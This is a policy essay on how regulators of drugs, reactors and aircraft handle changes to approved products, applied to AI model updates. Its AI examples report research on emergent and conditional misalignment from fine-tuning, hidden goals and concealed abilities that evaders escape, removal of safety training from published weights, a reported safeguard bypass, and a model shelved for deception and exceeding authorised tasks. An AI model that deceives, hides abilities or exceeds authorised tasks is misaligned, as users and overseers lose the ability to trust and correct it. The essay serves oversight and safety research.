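A regulator approves one version of a product, but companies usually change it afterwards. Drug makers move to new factories, nuclear plant operators replace pumps, and aircraft makers stretch old designs to fit more seats. A full review of every change would delay repairs for years, but without any review a company could win approval for one product and sell another. Regulators in all three industries therefore sort changes by how much harm they could do, and look closely only at the riskier ones.

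### How regulators sort changes

The FDA sorts changes to an approved drug into three grades, set out in the eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*. If a change has a substantial potential to affect the drug's quality, such as a new inactive ingredient or a different sterilisation method, the company needs approval before selling the altered version. For a moderate-risk change, the company notifies the FDA and may usually start selling after 30 days unless the agency objects. Once a year, the company reports the smallest changes, such as removing a colouring.

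Owners of nuclear plants make many changes without prior approval from the NRC. The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, known as 50.59, requires a licence amendment if a change meets any of eight criteria. Four apply to changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment failure that the plant's safety report already covers. The other four apply to changes that could cause a new type of accident, lead to an equipment failure with a new result, alter or exceed a limit on the barriers around radioactive material, or depart from the agreed methods of analysis. The owner decides whether any criterion applies, keeps a written justification and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

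Aviation's changed product rule dates from 2000, when companies were bringing out fewer new designs and repeatedly changing old ones, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. Under the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, the altered parts of an aircraft, and any areas the change affects, must generally meet current rules. The company may rely on older rules if the change isn't significant, if it doesn't affect the area in question, or if the newer rule would add little safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. Under the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, the company needs a new certificate if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine nearly the whole aircraft.

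Under all three rules, somebody has to predict what a change will affect before making it. An engineer who replaces a pump can do this because the plant's designers recorded what the pump is for, what it connects to and which accidents it helps prevent. But these predictions sometimes fail badly, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX, a derivative of a 1960s design. Experts also need help classifying changes. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2026) recommended updating the examples that the FAA gives companies for this purpose, after asking in 2024 for more time to develop them.

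Small changes can also add up. If each of 20 updates raises a product's failure rate by 5%, the final rate is about 2.7 times the original (1.05²⁰). When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it considers the change together with all relevant earlier ones. An AI regulator would similarly need to compare each update with the model it first approved as well as with the previous version.

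### Approving changes in advance

Medical software changes much more often than aircraft do, especially if its makers train it on data. For AI devices, the FDA lets the maker describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new application for each, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. The current guidance dates from 18 August 2025 and follows a version from December 2024, according to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). It applies to all three main routes to market, including the one for the highest-risk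 devices.

One of the first devices with such a plan was Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software analyses the live picture from a heart ultrasound and displays instructions for moving the probe, so that a nurse with no ultrasound experience can get images a cardiologist can use. In a study of 240 patients, eight such nurses got images that were, about 99% of the time, good enough to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

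A plan suits this software because the software does only one task. If the maker retrains it on pictures from more patients, cardiologists can grade a new set of images and compare the score with the old one. The maker doesn't need to check whether retraining changed the software's views on unrelated subjects, such as whether AI should rule the world, because it has none.

The FDA can similarly approve, in advance, the tests and pass marks for a type of drug manufacturing change. It may then require less reporting when a company makes that change.

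A frontier developer could write most of such a plan without much trouble. It would describe its tests and list the changes it intended to make, such as retraining the model on newer data, connecting it to new tools, or fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). But it would struggle to assess the effects of each change, because even a narrow change can affect behaviour that seems unrelated.

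### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

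Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't behave this way. Neither did models fine-tuned on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security lesson. Two training sets with much the same code therefore had very different effects because the requests in one included a few words of explanation.

Under a rule like 50.59, a developer would have had to decide whether fine-tuning a model on code could cause a new type of accident. Before 2025, most developers would probably have answered no, since even the researchers found the effect by chance.

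Ordinary fine-tuning, not just training on insecure code, can weaken a model's safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. A company that adapts an approved model to answer mortgage questions may therefore make it more willing to help with a pathogen, even if the training data never mentions pathogens.

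### What researchers found inside the models

If researchers could explain emergent misalignment, developers might be able to predict which changes are dangerous. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into patterns called features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then artificially strengthened each one to see whether it caused malicious answers. They kept the ten with the strongest effect.

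The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The researchers suggest that models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their original training text. In this explanation, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious characters because they make bad answers more likely, and the model picks up their other habits too.

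This kind of evidence might give a regulator an early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% for misbehaviour on the behavioural test. Misbehaviour appeared on the test only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security produced misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for harmless data from the same fields. In one model, strengthening a single feature raised the rate to 62%. But the features that changed most during fine-tuning were not reliably the ones that caused misbehaviour, so an inspector couldn't find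 the dangerous ones just by looking for the largest changes.

Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the problem to the erosion of earlier safety training. That can't fully explain it, because Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without such training became misaligned to a similar degree. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that bad behaviour spreads most to questions that the original model represents internally as similar to the training examples, and that the model isn't adopting a general evil character.

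Their theory makes the kind of prediction a regulator would want. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 questions was from the training data in the original model's internal representations. Across 12 combinations of model and data, closer questions tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). That is a strong result, though they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result. The measure also barely predicted how answers changed when they added a few random word fragments to a question. A more detailed measure did better, but building it required the fine-tuned model's answers, so a regulator couldn't use it to judge a change beforehand.

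Li and colleagues also found that a repair for one model can harm another. They took an internal pattern associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and removed it from a copy of the same model trained on bad medical advice. The copy's share of misaligned answers rose from about 4% to 15%. A developer who shows that a repair works after one update therefore can't assume that it will work after the next.

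Details as small as the length of the answers can affect the results too. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment and at first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice cured it and kept it from returning. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the cured model misbehave again.

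Interpretability researchers have learned a lot about one kind of surprising change, mostly after someone had discovered it from the model's behaviour. They can't yet predict which behaviours an arbitrary update will leave unchanged. Until they can, nobody can reliably tell a minor change to a frontier model from a major one, so a rule that relaxes scrutiny for minor changes is hard to justify.

### Retesting instead of predicting

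Software developers can reasonably reply that they don't need to predict a change's effects if they can measure them cheaply. A pivotal drug trial costs tens of millions of dollars or more. At a tenth of a cent per query, a developer could repeat a test of 10,000 requests for $10, and could do so after every update. Drug and aviation rules let companies skip tests partly because the tests are expensive. AI tests that cost this little could all be required every time.

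Tools already exist for testing a model after it has been fine-tuned. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe software that runs the model through seven safety tests and reports its average refusal rate, along with separate checks of its abilities. They warn against treating a higher refusal rate as proof of safety, because the rate can rise when a model refuses more requests in general, including harmless ones. The average can also hide a serious failure. If a model's refusal rate falls from 95% to 25% on one test and stays the same on the other six, the average drops by only 10 percentage points.

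*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning can make a model appear safer or less safe, depending on the test and the grader. A regulator would have to specify both in advance.

OpenAI learned the limits of retesting in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o far too flattering. The update had done well in automated tests and user trials. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery.

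A harder problem is that a change may cause misbehaviour only in particular circumstances. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. They asked the models the usual questions, first in the ordinary way and then with an instruction to write the answer inside Python code, as in the training examples.

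| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who reran only the ordinary questions would have approved the GPT-4o update with little doubt. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Even after training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, some models still misbehaved when prompts resembled code.

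These results are also a problem for plans that approve changes within stated limits. On some questions, misbehaviour peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and declined at higher shares. A developer who tested a model only at the two ends of a permitted range could miss worse behaviour in between. With a pump or a wing, by contrast, engineers often know which end of the range is dangerous.

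Regulators can improve retesting by requiring some test questions that imitate the new training data. Such questions would have caught the problems in both the code and fish examples. This works less well if a customer keeps its data private or nobody notices which detail of the data matters. Regulators could also require checks of the model's internals, such as measuring the toxic persona feature, alongside the behavioural tests. A developer could earn lighter review for a type of change by repeatedly predicting its effects correctly in advance.

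### What the approval would cover

Carpenter and Ezell's question of what counts as a new product has no obvious answer for AI. The simplest unit to approve is the exact set of weights, which an auditor can identify by its hash. But the same weights become more dangerous if someone connects them to a bank account or removes the filter that screens requests. An approval would therefore have to cover a whole configuration:

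- the weights
- the standing instructions and safety filters around them
- the tools and accounts the model can use
- who may fine-tune it, and on what kinds of data
- how many copies may work together

The regulator would treat any departure from this list as a change and require at least a retest. A model with 20 optional tools has about a million possible tool combinations (2²⁰). At $10 each, testing them all would cost about $10 million, less than one pivotal drug trial. With 30 tools, it would cost about $10 billion, so the developer would have to justify skipping most combinations, again by predicting how the model would behave in them.

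Companies other than the original developer make many of the changes. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that safety documents state that their findings apply to only one release, and that anyone who fine-tunes the model supply new tests. Aviation handles this with the supplemental type certificate. To get one, a firm that modifies another company's aircraft must show that the modified aircraft is still safe. The same arrangement would suit AI reasonably well because, as Seth and colleagues note, whoever fine-tuned the model is usually in the best position to measure and repair any damage. But many companies that adapt models lack the skill or access to do so.

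### Losing the power to withdraw

A regulator can tolerate some wrong predictions if it can undo the approval. When the FAA orders a fix for an unsafe aircraft, it can require the holder of the type certificate to design the fix and make it available to every operator. Developers that run a model on their own computers can act faster. OpenAI began withdrawing the update that made its model flatter users three days after finishing the release, and replaced it for users within about a day of starting the withdrawal.

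Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither it nor the regulator can do this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites research in which people removed a model's safety training with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. The developer can detect this and cut off access if a customer does it through the developer's own fine-tuning service, but not if the customer uses published weights. Public collections already hold millions of models, many of them altered from a much smaller number of originals, and people can alter them again.

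So a regulator deciding whether to allow a developer to release a model's weights would have to judge the versions that other people could make from them. It could require the developer to remove the safeguards from a copy, fine-tune it to be as dangerous as possible, and test the result. OpenAI did something similar in August 2025 before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of o3, a model the company already offered without publishing its weights. This test is much harder to pass than an ordinary one. Its result can also go out of date as fine-tuning methods improve, and published weights can't be taken back.

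## Can anyone judge the evidence competently and in time?

Evidence about a product, including a test of published weights, protects people only if reviewers can judge its quality before the product is out of date. The American agencies that approve drugs, reactors and aircraft have thousands of staff and still make serious mistakes. The public bodies that test AI models are far smaller and mostly see what developers agree to show them.

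### Staff, money and time

The figures below are approximate and mostly date from 2025 and 2026. The FDA figures cover food and medical devices as well as drugs, and the FAA figures cover only its aviation safety office. The AI Security Institute is the British counterpart of CAISI, the American testing centre.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Can it compel evidence? | Usual time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
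| FDA | More than 15,000 | $7 billion | Yes | 8 to 12 months for a new drug |
| NRC | More than 2,500 | $1 billion | Yes | Several years for a new design in the past, 18 months under the 2025 order |
| FAA aviation safety | 7,500 | Nearly $2 billion | Yes | 5 to 9 years for a new type of airliner |
| CAISI | A few dozen | $10 million to $15 million | No | Days or weeks, by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million | No | Days or weeks, by agreement |

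Sources give different figures for CAISI's budget. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, puts it at $11 million and has asked for $28 million for fiscal year 2027. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts it at $10 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts it at $15 million and estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year. If each employee costs $250,000 including overheads, $11 million would pay for 44 people and leave nothing for computing. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, agrees that CAISI could use more money, according to FedScoop (2026).

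Funding is the easiest of these problems to solve. A drug company pays the FDA more than $4 million with each full application, and about 20 fees of that size would cover IFP's estimate.

CAISI has done a good deal with the resources it has. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. That month it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

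Judging the evidence in time is harder, because AI companies can release several models during a single review. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, then Fable 5.1, then Fable 5.2 on 9 November, an average of about 11 weeks between versions. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks by the count of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A ten-month review of Fable 5 that began on its release date would finish in April 2027, five months after Fable 5.2 came out.

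Suppose five developers each submit a model every 11 weeks, or about 24 models a year in total. If each review takes 30 days, the regulator has about two under way at any time. If each takes ten months, the regulator has about 20 under way, most of them for models that the developers have already replaced.

The FDA's official review period somewhat understates how long its reviewers spend with the evidence, because they have usually been meeting the company and reading trial results for years before the final application arrives. An AI regulator that followed a model through training could also decide quickly at the end. One that first saw the model 30 days before release would have time to run its own tests, but probably not to check an explanation of how the model works.

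### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA had decades of experience and the power to demand any document when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. It kept the 1960s design but fitted larger engines, mounting them higher and further forward. In some steep manoeuvres the engine housings produced extra lift, which made it too easy for a pilot to keep pulling the nose up. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail.

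In the first design, MCAS acted only when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was steep and the g-force was high. It could tilt the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, test flights revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, where g-forces are normal. Boeing therefore dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after a pilot corrected it. From then on, one faulty angle sensor was enough to make it push the nose down repeatedly.

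Boeing had classified unintended MCAS action in normal flight as a "major" failure, and kept that classification after the redesign. The ban on single faults covers only catastrophic failures, so this classification allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor. The classification was based on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds.

The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption by moving the tail in a simulator, without simulating the broken sensor that might cause the movement, so the pilots didn't face the alarms that a broken sensor also sets off. According to a House committee's 2020 investigation, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic.

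The FAA didn't learn of that session. American law lets it appoint a manufacturer's own employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this programme, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. By late 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans. The House investigators found that at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the ten-second response, and none told the agency.

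The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training didn't. The training officials had agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because they believed it would act only in rare conditions. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training light, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions.

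On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. In December, its analysts estimated that without a repair, the 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

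The MAX returned to service after 20 months, with software that compares two sensors, acts only once per event and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter. In December 2020 Congress also changed the certification rules. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and it can't delegate decisions about a novel critical feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

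### Getting the maker's knowledge to the judge

If Boeing had been required only to understand how MCAS worked, it would have passed. Its engineers had designed every part of the system, and one of its pilots had seen what it could do. But in 2019 a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions found that Boeing's documents described MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for FAA reviewers to see how the whole system worked.

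An AI developer's knowledge is likely to be just as scattered, and more of it will be informal. A regulator could require a running record of every experiment that bears on a safety claim, including those that counted against the claim, and have one team read all of it. The regulator could also reopen the risk rating whenever a system is given more power, as MCAS was when its limit rose fourfold. Embedded evaluators might help most with results that nobody writes down, since they can talk to the people who ran the experiments.

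AI developers often make an assumption much like the one about pilots. They argue that a dangerous action would do little harm because a person or a monitoring system would notice and stop it. A regulator should ask to see this claim tested with realistic distractions, on people who don't know what is about to go wrong.

### Who can check a claim about a model's internals

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) writes that the US government currently lacks the model access, up-to-date methods and skilled people needed to evaluate frontier models. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its methods jointly with the companies. Khan thinks this would fill the gap quickly but isn't necessary, because the government could acquire what it lacks. She thinks a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of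 private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

Companies employ most of the leading interpretability researchers, but judging a discovery takes less skill than making one. FDA statisticians, who don't discover drugs themselves, rerun companies' analyses on the records of individual patients and often find problems. If a developer said that an internal pattern caused its model to refuse dangerous requests, an official with the model's weights and enough computing power could repeat the developer's test by suppressing the pattern and checking whether the model still refused new dangerous requests. A few dozen good researchers could probably check the handful of claims that matter most.

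Access to a model's weights makes it much easier to find flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data all succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. But the researchers had planted the flaw themselves, and the model was much weaker than today's.

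In another exercise in 2025, run by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to hide their abilities and a second team tried to identify those models. The second team couldn't reliably tell them from harmless ones, even with tools for examining the models' internal workings. So a government can assemble capable people, give them full access and still get an uncertain answer.

These exercises would be a useful way to test evaluators before licensing them. A regulator could plant flaws in test models and license only the evaluators who found most of them. The results would also give the regulator an error rate for each method.

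Government testers have shown they can find faults in safeguards by attacking them. Anthropic reports that CAISI and the British institute discovered a range of vulnerabilities in its filters against misuse, before and after release. The testers worked under voluntary agreements, on versions the company gave them.

### Who pays the evaluator

If governments can't judge the evidence, private evaluators will, and developers may look for lenient ones. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". Suppose each of four evaluators has an independent 20% chance of passing a model that it should fail. A company that can try all four and publish only the most favorable verdict has a 59% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.8⁴).

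Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on qualities such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign those with the highest ratings to developers in high-stakes cases. Evaluators might need a licence, and might have to disclose their funding and shareholdings and wait before taking a job with a developer. The industry could pay them through a common fund.

There is good evidence for part of this package. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested something similar in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass off an illegal reading as a legal one, and that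 the factories polluted less. The effect might be smaller for AI, because a pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement about a model's motives.

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf objects to letting AI companies design their own supervision at all. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors, Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators, work inside banks because the law requires it and the government can punish the bank. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators with the same skills who work beside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for those jobs. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will come from the industry's own backers. He expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved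 Enron's books.

Karpf is right that an evaluator who depends on an invitation is in a weak position, and METR has admitted feeling pressure from this. The pay gap matters less. Regulators in every technical industry earn less than the people they regulate, and many later go to work for that industry, yet the FDA still refuses to approve some drugs. Legal power doesn't guarantee good supervision. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, and the Federal Reserve later concluded that they had been too slow to force changes. Voluntary access is worth having while no law requires access, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for such a law.

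### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

In June 2026 the US government took a frontier model off the market for the first time, even though it had no approval law. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company an order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic.

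Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls of this kind.

On the day of the order, an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department had acted after another company said it had bypassed the safeguards on Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says instead that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5, not Mythos, to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere anything the ban denied them. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, and officials may have had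 intelligence they couldn't share.

Mythos 5 returned on 26 June for more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

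Nobody has published the standard of evidence the government used to impose or lift the ban. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls based on the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, and wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear what had changed officials' minds.

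A government that suspects a serious danger has to be able to act before it has proof. The FDA can stop a clinical trial with a phone call, but it must then send the company written reasons within 30 days. Meeting a similar duty would have taken the Commerce Department little effort and let outsiders judge whether it had overreacted. Government testers had also helped to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, so the company behind Fable had cooperated with one part of the government before another imposed a ban.

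Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are now drafting a scale for rating such bypasses. It scores how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs, and how easily people can find it. Comparison with existing tools is the right place to start, and by Anthropic's account the Amazon finding would score close to zero on that measure. But the scale has no agreed point at which a government should step in, and companies that sell models are writing it.

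### A framework the public can't read

The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June was meant to make such decisions more regular. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final. The next day the White House previewed it to selected companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

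Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in August that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, which could last up to 30 days, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. This goes some way towards treating internal use as dangerous. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so the review would not cover most of training.

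The framework excludes open models, although a mistaken release does the most lasting damage there.

Officials have a fair argument for keeping test questions secret, since developers could train models to pass published tests and attackers could learn from them. That argument doesn't apply to the rules on which models need review, who decides, and what a company can do if it disagrees. Drug and nuclear regulators publish their reasons for approving a product, so outside experts can find mistakes in them.

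The government has also become less open about its results. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asks about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The National Security Agency has taken a leading role in the new programme, and one of its senior officials wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency has the expertise and the secure computers that CAISI lacks, but it is not used to explaining its decisions in public.

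At least some companies are taking part in early government testing. Forlini (2026) reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave them early access to a cybersecurity model the same month.

### OpenAI's own gate

The clearest refusal of 2026 came from a developer. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

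OpenAI gave up revenue to do this while competing with other developers. Its own testers had found a problem that the federal review might well have missed, because a model can do nothing alarming on the June order's hacking benchmarks and still deceive its users. OpenAI's staff also had the training records and earlier versions of the model to compare, which outside reviewers seldom get.

But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as failure, and it could have decided differently if a competitor had been further ahead. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if it passed every test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, it might only have learned to hide its deception, as Google's model did with its shortcuts. To rule that out, an outside judge would need at least the failed model, its test results and a full account of what OpenAI changed in training.
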